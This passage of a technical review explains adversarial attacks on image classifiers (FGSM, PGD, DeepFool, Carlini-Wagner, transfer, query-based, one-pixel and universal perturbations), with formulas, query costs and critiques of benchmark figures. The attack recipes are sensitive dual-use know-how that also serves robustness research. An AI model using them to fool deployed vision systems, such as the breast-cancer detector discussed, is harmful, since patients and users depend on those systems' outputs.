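A linear model shows why such small changes can have a large effect. ImageNet classifiers often take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total. Suppose every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and ε is 4/255.

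- If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6.
- If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. The typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.06.

The ratio is √150,528, or about 388, and it doesn't depend on the weights' common size or on ε. Goodfellow and colleagues write the aligned shift as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The budget ε limits each value separately, so an image with more values lets the attacker add up more small changes.

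The example overstates the effect, because networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, which keep their scores from becoming huge. But even if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the aligned shift grows with √n while the random shift stays the same.

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to distinguish threes from sevens in MNIST, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A deeper network that classified all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4% at the same budget. A quarter of the pixel range is a very large budget for a photograph, but the researchers defend it for MNIST because the digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them. They also report an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, but they rescaled the images first,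 which makes the result harder to compare with later ones.

### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and relies on it for the whole distance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, instead took small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. This is the basic iterative method (BIM):

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

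Here α is the step size and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Clip brings back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, with ε = 4 and α = 1 on the 0–255 scale. FGSM moves it to 96 or 104, or leaves it at 100 if its gradient is exactly zero. BIM might raise it for three steps, lower it for two when the gradient changes sign, and finish at 101.

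Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 5 gradient calculations at ε = 4 and 20 at ε = 16.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard name for this procedure in optimisation. Mądry and colleagues start it from a random point within the budget, and can repeat it from other points and keep the best result. For each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The final perturbations were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out an isolated perturbation with a much higher loss.

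More steps make an attack more effective against a model trained to resist it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, then attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step FGSM attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

The best-known ImageNet figures come from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), who attacked the classifier Inception v3 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They report that FGSM gives a top-1 error rate (the share of images for which the model's first choice is wrong) of 63–69% at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Akhtar and Mian repeat the 63–69% range in their 2018 survey. It includes images that the model gets wrong without any attack. FGSM reduced accuracy from about 78% to between 31% and 37%.

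The same paper gives top-1 accuracy for three related attacks:

| Attack on Inception v3 | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| BIM, away from the correct class | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM, towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

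Taking many steps away from the correct class worked hardly better than taking a single step towards the least likely one. Taking many steps towards the least likely class worked much better, leaving only 0.7% of images correctly classified at 16/255. The 25.9% in the second row is therefore a poor estimate of how many images Inception v3 can classify correctly under attack at that limit.

### DeepFool: the nearest boundary

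Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues returned to the search for the smallest change but replaced the slow optimiser with geometry. For a linear classifier with two classes, the sign of f(x) = w·x + b decides the class, and the boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. The shortest route to it is a straight line at right angles:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

If f(x) = 2 and w = (3, 4), then r = (−0.24, −0.32). This change has a length of 0.4 and brings f exactly to zero.

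A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool approximates f by a straight slope at the current image, moves to where that slope reaches zero, and repeats until the label changes. It then makes the total perturbation 2% larger, because the steps often end on the boundary itself. With more than two classes, the attacker calculates the distance to the boundary of each other class, using the difference between that class's score and the original one:

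distance to class k ≈ |fₖ − f₀| / ‖∇fₖ − ∇f₀‖,

where f₀ is the score of the original class. DeepFool then moves towards the nearest boundary. The attacker can't choose which wrong answer comes out.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. On the CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds, compared with over 50 for L-BFGS, and found slightly smaller changes. On downloaded ImageNet networks, it took 0.51 seconds per image for CaffeNet and 0.80 for GoogLeNet, about ten times as long as FGSM. On GoogLeNet, its changes averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM.

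That comparison is unfair to FGSM because FGSM is designed for the ℓ∞ norm and because the researchers gave it one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When they measured both attacks in ℓ∞ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FGSM's changes were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. An accurate measure is still useful, because a crude attack overestimates the change needed to fool a network.

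### Carlini and Wagner's attack

By 2016 defensive distillation seemed to have stopped the existing attacks. The defender trains one network, softens its output probabilities, and trains a second network of the same size to reproduce them. In the original tests the attack success rate fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner showed that the defence had mainly hidden the gradient. It made the logits roughly 100 times larger, so the softmax output was almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. The gradient was then so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to zero.

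Their attack works on the logits, before the softmax function. For a target class t, it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ),

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. If the correct class has a logit of 8 and the target has 5, f is 3, and the optimiser has a reason to close the gap. With κ = 0, f reaches zero once the target catches up, and only the size of the change is left to reduce. A larger κ makes the target class win by a margin, which helps an attacker who wants to use the image against another model.

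In this formula, c multiplies the classification term rather than the size of the change, so the attacker wants the smallest c that works. Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search. They also replace each pixel value with ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any number w, so the optimiser can change w without producing an invalid image.

They tested seven versions of f. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which earlier attacks had used. It needed changes to the image up to about three times as large as the best version did. The target's probability and its gradient are both tiny at the original image. In one measurement the gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ there and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the optimiser moves quickly towards the target without keeping the change small.

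This precision takes much more computation than FGSM, which needs only one gradient calculation. To compare objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each, a total of 200,000 gradient calculations. Still, none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per run, which is fast enough for someone who needs a single image.

They compared attacks on 1,000 images that Inception v3 classified correctly. Their untargeted attack changed images by an average of 0.32 in ℓ2 distance, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. They also built an ℓ∞ version, which penalises every pixel change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all the changes are below it. The table gives the average largest change to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, with the success rate in brackets.

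| Attack on Inception v3 | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | – (0%) |
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

One step on the 0–255 scale is 0.0039, so all three attacks could make Inception v3 give some wrong answer with an average change of about one step. The new attack improved mainly on targeted results. Carlini and Wagner write that they can obtain any label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel. Their averages don't support this for a typical image, because a random target took about 1.5 steps and the least likely class about 2.5.

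FGSM's 100% here and the 63–69% error rate from Kurakin and colleagues come from different tests. Kurakin and colleagues used one budget for all images and made one attempt at each. Carlini and Wagner searched for the best ε for each image, and their best case uses the easiest of 100 randomly chosen target classes.

Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, and rounding to them can undo a change this small. Carlini and Wagner rounded every image before counting an attack as successful, and adjusted pixels one at a time when rounding had weakened the attack. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored rounding, which rarely mattered when they changed pixels by 10% of the range.

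All of these measurements are old. GoogLeNet dates from 2014 and Inception v3 from 2015, and even the 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues illustrates FGSM with a single photograph and VGG-19, a network from 2014. The scores that *VanillaBench* took from the RobustBench leaderboard don't replace them, because those models were all trained against attacks. The older results show that an undefended ImageNet classifier of that period could lose nearly all its accuracy at 8/255, but they don't give a figure for a current backbone. Measuring that would require an iterated attack with a stated budget.

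### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues first explained adversarial examples through the geometry of the data. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel combinations. Researchers often call this part the data manifold, and training gives a model little information about what lies just outside it. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find.

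Their noise experiment fits that description, but later results make the pockets look much larger and more common than the word suggests. Mądry and colleagues found harmful perturbations from every random starting point they plotted. Along the straight lines between pairs of these perturbations, the loss stayed well above that of a random point, so the perturbations seem to lie in a broad region rather than in isolated pockets. Neither experiment measured how far an adversarial image lies from the natural images, so the wider idea that models behave badly off the manifold could still be right.

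Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because these make training easier, and small aligned changes then add up, as in the worked example. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes this explanation as generally accepted.

There is good evidence for part of it. In the MNIST tests by Szegedy and colleagues, fooling a purely linear classifier took an average change of 0.062, and fooling two networks with hidden layers took 0.058 and 0.065, so depth made little difference. Forcing the linear model to use smaller weights raised the necessary change to 0.1 and then 0.14, as the formula εmn would predict, but it also raised the model's test error from 7.4% to 20%.

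The strongest direct challenge to the linear explanation comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at bends. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. In the experiments, they lay on different pieces, and there were more bends in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

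Carlini and Wagner measured the target's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its correlation with a straight line was above 0.9. This is compatible with the previous result, though it seems to be the opposite, because a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight overall. A correlation above 0.9 is also a fairly weak test of straightness. The curve y = x² between 0 and 1 has a correlation of about 0.97 with a straight line, although its slope changes from 0 to 2.

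The Inception v3 results show that the linear approximation fails at larger values of ε. In a linear model, doubling ε doubles the shift in the score, so accuracy should keep falling. But the one-step attack in the first table left 27.2% accuracy at both 4/255 and 8/255, and 29.5% at 16/255. Linearity explains quite well why a very small step is enough to fool a network, but it explains little about the effect of larger steps.

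Others blame high-frequency signals, the fine changes from one pixel to the next, which an attacker could alter without changing what a person sees. Random noise is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because it spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, including high ones, yet large amounts of it barely affected the MNIST network. Zhang and colleagues also cite networks that are vulnerable to low-frequency changes, so fine detail may be one thing that attackers exploit, but it can't be the only one.

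The last explanation is that models learn patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. One example is the classifier for threes and sevens, which was right 98.4% of the time. The most damaging perturbation consists of the signs of its weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that a person wouldn't recognise it as having anything to do with threes and sevens. Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on separate images, which makes sense if both sets of images contain the same predictive patterns.

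However, adversarial examples transferred less often than they should have if shared patterns were the full explanation. Examples made for one of the two hidden-layer networks fooled the other only 20.3% of the time, and 6.6% in the opposite direction, although the networks differed mainly in size. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Szegedy and colleagues used the smallest change that fooled the first network, so a slightly different boundary in the second would be enough to make it fail.

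The pattern explanation and the linear one are also compatible. Linearity explains how tiny changes can add up to a large effect, and the patterns in the data help explain why the network's weights point in directions that people don't notice.

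## Attacks by someone who lacks the model's weights

An attacker without the victim model's weights can still use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a surrogate model and sends them to the victim. In a query attack, the attacker sends the victim many slightly different images and uses its outputs to decide what to try next.

A query attack doesn't need a surrogate, but it can take thousands of requests, which the victim's owner can monitor or limit. Wang and colleagues cite score-based attacks that combine the two approaches, starting from a surrogate's gradient and correcting it with the victim's scores.

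### Momentum

The attack that works best on the surrogate often works poorly on other models. The basic iterative method follows the surrogate's gradient, recomputing it after every small step, so the final perturbation depends on details of the surrogate's loss that another model may not share. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting to the surrogate.

The momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the total:

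gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

Here θ stands for the surrogate's weights, g starts at zero, and μ controls how much of the old total carries over. The denominator is the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Dividing by it gives every step's gradient the same size, so a step with an unusually large gradient can't dominate the total.

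If μ = 1 and the scaled gradients for one pixel value are 3, 2 and −1 over three steps, the running totals are 3, 5 and 4, so MI-FGSM raises the value at every step. Plain iteration would raise it twice and then lower it. With μ = 0, the two methods are the same.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran their benchmark on 1,000 ImageNet-type images, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. The default surrogate is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. The budget is 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and untargeted attacks take ten steps of 1.6/255. A pixel value therefore reaches the full budget only if it moves in the same direction at every step. Momentum makes that more likely, so part of its advantage may come from making larger changes within the same limit.

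The table shows how often each victim model misclassified the attacked images. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The last column shows results for a model trained on adversarial examples.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
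| Plain iteration | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.7% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

Plain iteration fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers worse than a single step of FGSM. Early experiments cited in the survey by Zhang and colleagues also found weaker transfer from iterated attacks. The survey also cites later work arguing that iterated attacks can transfer well if something steadies their gradients, and the MI-FGSM row supports that argument.

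VMI-FGSM and the Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) also use gradients from points near the current image. VMI-FGSM adds a correction to the gradient at the current image, equal to the average gradient nearby minus the current gradient. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the current gradient cancels out, leaving only the average, so the attacker follows the general slope of the area and ignores small bumps. GRA also averages over nearby points and reduces the effect of pixel values whose gradients keep changing sign.

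Attacks built on ResNet-50 generally transfer better to other convolutional networks than to transformers, but the pattern is uneven. Plain iteration fooled two convolutional networks, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3, on 33.6% and 17.7% of images, and fooled Swin, a transformer, on 15.7%. An attacker therefore can't predict the transfer rate well just from knowing that the target is also a convolutional network.

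The benchmark's averages include the surrogate itself, ResNet-50, so they overstate transfer to other models. Plain iteration averages 27.7% over all 13 models but only 21.7% without ResNet-50, while FGSM's average drops only from 30.3% to 28.7%. FGSM's lead in transfer is therefore 7.0 percentage points, compared with 2.6 in the published averages.

### Six ways to make an attack transfer

All six families of transfer attack are designed to make the perturbation less specific to one surrogate. For each family, the table lists the method with the highest published average and its success rate on ViT, which none of these attacks uses as a surrogate.

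| Family | How it helps an example transfer | Highest average | Success on ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Momentum or averaging keeps the perturbation from following every detail of the surrogate's gradient | MEF | 68.4% |
| Input transformation | The perturbation has to work on resized, shifted or mixed copies of the image | OPS | 90.6% |
| New objective | The attacker disrupts internal features that other models are likely to share | BFA | 52.7% |
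| Generation-based | A generator trained on many images learns patterns that work beyond a single image | LTP | 53.5% |
| Model-related | Changes to the surrogate's training or gradient calculation make its gradients more useful against other models | DRA | 75.3% |
| Ensemble | The perturbation has to fool several surrogates together | MBA | 53.7% |

An attacker can combine these families, so this isn't a ranking of them. Most attacks that use transformations, new objectives or altered models already compute their steps with MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to compare methods within a family and then test which combinations work together.

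Using several surrogates helps even with a simple method. MI-FGSM fools ViT on 14.5% of images when the attacker uses only ResNet-50. A basic ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 raises this to 32.2%, although all four are convolutional networks. All four are available as public pre-trained models, so the attacker needs only additional computation.

The benchmark doesn't support one of the survey's conclusions about ensembles. Wang and colleagues write that simple ensembles do worse than four methods that adjust the surrogates' weights in the ensemble or regularise their gradients. In their own results, only one of the four, AdaEA, has a higher average than the basic ensemble, at 67.1% against 66.8%. SVRE averages 66.2%, SMER 65.3% and CWA 59.7%. MBA, which instead samples many variants of the surrogates, does much better, at 74.1%.

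### Newer methods that lose to older ones

Wang and colleagues single out two of the newer attacks that fail to beat older baselines. AI-FGTM (2022) averages 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM (2024) averages 39.9%, while VMI-FGSM (2021) averages 52.7%. AI-FGTM also does worse than MI-FGSM (2018), which averages 38.3%.

Other later attacks also do worse than earlier ones. The survey lists gradient-based attacks in chronological order, and 10 of the 21 after VMI-FGSM have a lower average than it does. Among attacks that transform the image, DEM, from 2020, averaged 68.1%. Several later ones averaged less, including Admix at 56.6% and LPM at 39.7%.

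Wang and colleagues point out that researchers can make a new attack look strong by leaving the best earlier attack of its kind out of the comparison, or by comparing an image-transformation attack with gradient-based ones, which usually transfer less well.

The benchmark gives every untargeted method ten steps, but some methods use more computation per step than others. An attack that calculates 20 gradients per step calculates 200 in total, while MI-FGSM calculates ten. Some of the newer methods may therefore transfer less well but perform better relative to the computation they use. The survey recommends that future papers report the amount of computation, but its own results don't include it.

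The same attack can also give different results depending on how researchers set up the test. The popular software library torchvision has released new weights for its ResNet models, so two papers that both name ResNet-50 may have used different weights. Wang and colleagues report that the new weights are more robust than the old ones. They also criticise papers that test images with unrounded pixel values.

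### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks transfer much less often, even though the benchmark allows them 300 steps. The Logit attack, which raises the target class's raw score directly, succeeds on 22.8% of images against VGG-16 and 2.4% against ViT. Everywhere Attack, which attacks many small regions of the image, reaches 64.2% and 23.0%.

L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to combine, matches or beats Everywhere Attack on all 13 models in Wang and colleagues' table, even though it was designed for untargeted use. It reaches 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call Everywhere Attack the state of the art on nearly every model they tested. An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer would do better with L2T, at least from this surrogate and at this budget.

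### The adversarially trained model

The adversarially trained model misclassifies nearly the same share of images under each weak attack, with 40.0% under FGSM, 39.7% under plain iteration and 40.6% under MI-FGSM. Plain iteration succeeds on only 7.5% of images against an ordinary ViT, so a reader could conclude that it transfers five times as well to the adversarially trained model.

Most of that 40% probably consists of images that the model gets wrong without any attack. The benchmark's success formula includes such images unless someone removes them first. Wang and colleagues don't mention removing them or report the model's clean accuracy, so this explanation is an inference. It fits the pattern well, though, because a fixed set of ordinary mistakes would give every weak attack about the same score.

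The targeted results also suggest this. A model's ordinary mistakes seldom match the attacker's chosen class, so they add almost nothing to a targeted score. All but one of the targeted attacks succeed on between 0.0% and 0.3% of images against this model. This is only supporting evidence, because targeted attacks transfer poorly to most defended models. The exception, a targeted version of OPS, scores 45.2% on the adversarially trained model but only 19.7% on VGG-16, which has no defence. That result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

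A rough calculation shows how much the counting method could matter. Suppose the model misclassifies 380 of the 1,000 original images, and no attack corrects any of them.

- Plain iteration's 39.7% is 397 errors, of which 17 are new. That is 17 / 620, or 2.7% of the images the model first got right.
- GRA's 49.7% includes 117 new errors, or 18.9%.
- OPS's 60.9% includes 229 new errors, or 36.9%.

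On this assumption, plain iteration barely affects the model, while OPS still does serious damage. The published figures make the gap between the two attacks look much smaller. The low scores on ordinary models could have the same problem, since some of the 7.5% for ViT may also be mistakes the model would make without an attack. Researchers could settle this by reporting each model's error rate on the unaltered images alongside the attack results.

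### Why adversarial examples transfer

One explanation in the survey by Zhang and colleagues is that different models learn similar features or draw similar boundaries between classes. If so, an attacker who disrupts the surrogate's features should also disrupt the victim's. The benchmark supports this only for some features. BFA, which suppresses features specific to the surrogate and strengthens those that other models are likely to use, averages 71.6%. ILA, which increases the difference between the original and attacked features at one layer, averages 37.7%, slightly below MI-FGSM.

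Another explanation is that adversarial examples fill large, dense regions of the space of possible images, so two models with different boundaries could still both be wrong across much of the same region. This agrees with experiments by Mądry and colleagues, who found harmful perturbations from every random starting point they plotted.

A third idea is that an attacker can fool a model by moving an image in many independent directions, and the more of these directions each model has, the more likely two models are to share some. Zhang and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues, who estimated that adversarial examples for MNIST form a space of about 25 dimensions, or about 3% of the 784 dimensions (one per pixel) of an MNIST image. This estimate helps to explain how often an example fools both models. It doesn't explain why the models share these directions, because saying that their spaces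 overlap is close to saying that some examples fool both.

Wang and colleagues put more emphasis on the shape of the surrogate's loss. A model with a slightly different loss is more likely to correctly classify an adversarial example on a narrow peak than one on a broad plateau. MEF and PGN search for flat regions and have the two highest averages among gradient-based attacks, 77.5% and 70.6%. But GNP also searches for flat regions and averages only 43.6%, so aiming for flatness is not enough. The more successful methods also sample the loss at nearby points, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of this sampling from that of flatness.

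### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the victim returns a score for each class, an attacker can estimate its gradient without a surrogate. ZOO does this by changing one pixel value slightly in each direction and comparing the results. For a function f of the victim's scores, the estimate for pixel value i is

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h,

where h is a small number and eᵢ changes only value i. Suppose f is the probability of the correct class and h is 0.01. If the victim returns 0.902 after the increase and 0.898 after the decrease, the slope is 0.004 / 0.02 = 0.2. The attacker should therefore lower that pixel value. If the service rounds its scores to two decimal places, both answers are 0.90 and the estimated slope is zero.

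Each pixel value needs two queries, which quickly becomes expensive:

- A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one complete gradient takes 6,144 queries.
- A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so one complete gradient takes 301,056 queries, and ten steps take about three million.

ZOO reduces the number of queries by updating only some of the values at each step. It can also search for a small perturbation and enlarge it to fit the image. A perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels has only 3,072 values, whatever the size of the image. Searching for a smaller perturbation saves queries but limits the attacker to coarser patterns.

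### Searching with labels only

Small changes to an image rarely alter the model's label, so the Boundary Attack, by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, starts from an image the model already misclassifies, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. The attacker then gradually moves it towards the original image while keeping it misclassified.

At each step, the attacker moves the image slightly sideways in a random direction and slightly towards the original, then queries the victim model. If the label is still wrong, they keep the new image; otherwise, they discard it and try another move. The search is slow because each answer gives only one bit of information.

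Later methods such as QEBA get more information from each round. The attacker first finds a point on the boundary between the correct class and the wrong ones, using a binary search along a straight line. Each query halves the segment that contains the boundary, so ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The attacker then tries small random changes around that point. To estimate a direction away from the correct class, the attacker adds the changes that keep the label wrong, subtracts the ones that don't, and averages the result.

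Each round takes 110 queries, 100 for the random changes and ten for the binary search, so 50 rounds take 5,500. If a service limits each user to 100 queries a day, the attack would take 55 days from a single account.

### The one-pixel attack

The one-pixel attack is a score-based search in which the attacker may change only one pixel but can give it any colour. It is therefore an ℓ0 attack, and the altered pixel may be easy to see.

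A candidate solution has five numbers: the pixel's row, its column, and its red, green and blue values. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, which gives roughly 17 billion candidates. Trying them all would take far too many queries, so Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly improves a population of candidates.

The method makes a new candidate by taking one existing candidate and adding part of the difference between two others. If their column numbers are 10, 20 and 12, and the method adds half the difference, the new column is 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 12) = 14. The attacker computes the other four numbers the same way, queries the victim, and keeps the new candidate only if its score is better than its parent's. With 400 candidates and 100 rounds, the search takes 400 + 400 × 100 = 40,400 queries, unless it succeeds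 earlier.

The best-known success rate for the one-pixel attack is out of date. Akhtar and Mian's 2018 survey gives it as 70.97% of the tested images. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives lower published rates of up to 68% on CIFAR-10 and around 16% on ImageNet. The drop from 71% to 68% is minor. The larger problem is that readers could apply the older figure to photographs of ordinary size, where the attack works much less often.

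Image size is a likely reason. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.002% of a 224 × 224 image. Morshed and colleagues also mention the richer features of ImageNet images. Comparing the two datasets can't separate these explanations, because their classes and photographs differ as well as their resolution.

The 2026 review also repeats the old figure. One of its tables gives a success rate of 63–71% for CIFAR-10. Another gives 42–71% for differential evolution on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet together, while the text gives "up to 42%" for the same two datasets. A reader looking for the success rate on ImageNet could conclude that it is 16%, 42% or 71%.

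Morshed and colleagues warn that success rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, and their summary of newer attacks illustrates the problem. They credit CriPI with an 83% success rate on CIFAR-10, but their table shows that it changed five pixels. RISOPA is reportedly 57 times faster than differential evolution, but it needs partial access to the model. OPPSLA, which searches for a small program that chooses the pixels, needs a third as many queries. OPA4HR, which estimates gradients from score differences and adds momentum, cuts queries by 50.3%. The review gives no absolute query counts for either OPPSLA or OPA4HR.

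Researchers attacked a published IBM breast-cancer model that detects dividing cells in tissue images and that hospitals or software companies could reuse. Morshed and colleagues report 91% success at making the model label dividing cells as normal, and note that making it label normal cells as dividing was harder. Another entry in the review describes the 91% as success in reducing the model's confidence, a weaker result, so it is unclear how many diagnoses changed.

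The review covers 32 studies, most of them on small or narrow datasets. Its account of how it selected them is hard to believe, because it reports removing 3,647 duplicates from 3,929 search results, leaving 282, although 3,113 of the results came from Google Scholar alone. Nearly all the evidence comes from convolutional networks, with almost no standardised results for vision transformers or CLIP's image encoders. Neither the 68% nor the 16% is therefore a useful estimate for a system built on these newer models.

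## Attacks computed on a public backbone against models fine-tuned from it

A company that fine-tunes a public backbone may keep its data and final weights private, and an attacker may not know what classes the fine-tuned model uses. The attacker can still download the original backbone and look for changes to an image that disrupt the backbone's features. This is a special kind of transfer attack in which the victim was fine-tuned from the surrogate.

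### How a change in features reaches the user's model

The user's model is h(g(x)), where g is the public backbone and h is the user's head. If the user trains only the head, the attacker can compute exactly what the head will receive. For example, the backbone might map a leaf photograph to two features, (3, 1), and the head might use the first as the score for "healthy" and the second as the score for "rust". An attacker who changes the pixels until the features become (1, 4) gets the answer "rust" without having seen the head. The attacker can't be certain of success, because a head that relied on other features might keep its answer, but a large shift in many features is likely to change any head's answer. If the altered image has the same features as another photograph, every head must give the two images the same label.

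Fine-tuning the backbone replaces g with a slightly different function, so the attacker's calculation becomes an approximation. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) measured the overall size of the change in each layer's weights during fine-tuning, in two ResNets and a vision transformer. The early layers changed least. This makes sense because early layers detect edges and textures, which photographs of cars, birds and food all contain. However, later layers of a ResNet have more weights, so unless Ban and Dong corrected for this, the measure would be larger for those layers even if every weight moved equally. A vision transformer's blocks are all the same size, so that network gives better evidence.

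*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the features, rather than the weights, of a backbone and its fine-tuned version on the same images. The features were more alike for adversarial images than for clean ones. Fine-tuning used only clean images, and it apparently changed how the model handled those more than how it handled adversarial ones.

### One perturbation for every image

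Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who also developed DeepFool, found that one fixed perturbation can fool a classifier on most images. This is a universal perturbation. For a classifier F, the attacker looks for a single δ such that

F(x + δ) ≠ F(x) for most images x, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of sample images:

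1. Add the current δ to the next image. If the label has already changed, go on to another image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest further change r that takes x + δ across a class boundary.
3. Add r to δ, then bring δ back within the budget.

The attacker repeats this until δ fools the classifier on a chosen share of the sample images, about 80% in the original work. After that, the attacker only has to add δ to a new image to attack it.

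Each step depends on the boundaries between the original classes, and a user who replaces the head discards those boundaries. Ban and Dong attached a linear head to a public ResNet-101 and computed a universal perturbation in this way. The perturbation caused an error rate of 88.1% on ImageNet, but only 43.9% on average across ten models fine-tuned from the same backbone. A later version of the algorithm that added momentum reached 94.6% on ImageNet and 59.4% on the fine-tuned models.

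### Early attacks on transfer learning

Two earlier papers attacked features rather than class boundaries. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Bolun Wang and colleagues assumed that the user had kept some of the backbone's layers frozen. The attacker chooses a target image from the class they want, then alters another image until its features at the last frozen layer match the target's. The later layers then receive nearly the same input as they would from the target image, whatever the user has trained them to do. An attacker who wants a face-recognition system to mistake them for a particular person needs a photograph of that person.

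Rezaei and Liu removed that requirement in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019). Their attacker makes an image that strongly activates one of the backbone's output features and keeps the others low. A model with a single-layer head will tend to predict the class that gives that feature the most weight. The attacker doesn't know which class that is, so they try one feature after another, which takes at most 2,048 images for a backbone with 2,048 features.

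Both attacks suit a backbone that the user has left unchanged. More recent researchers have also tested what happens when the user retrains it.

### Raising the first layer's activations

Ban and Dong built a universal perturbation on the layer that fine-tuning changes least. If f₁(x) is the output of the backbone's first layer, the attacker solves

minimise −E‖f₁(x + δ)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.05,

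where E is the average over ImageNet images. The minus sign means that the attacker makes the first layer's activations as large as possible. The loss uses no label and doesn't even compare the result with the original image's features. In the researchers' pictures of a car classifier's features, the perturbation raises all the activations and hides the signals from tyres and lamps.

They also tested two refinements. One raises the second layer's activations as well. The other mixes in random-noise images of varying brightness and contrast to keep the perturbation from fitting ImageNet's statistics too closely. The attacker needs the backbone's weights and its pre-training images, but doesn't need to know anything about the user's task.

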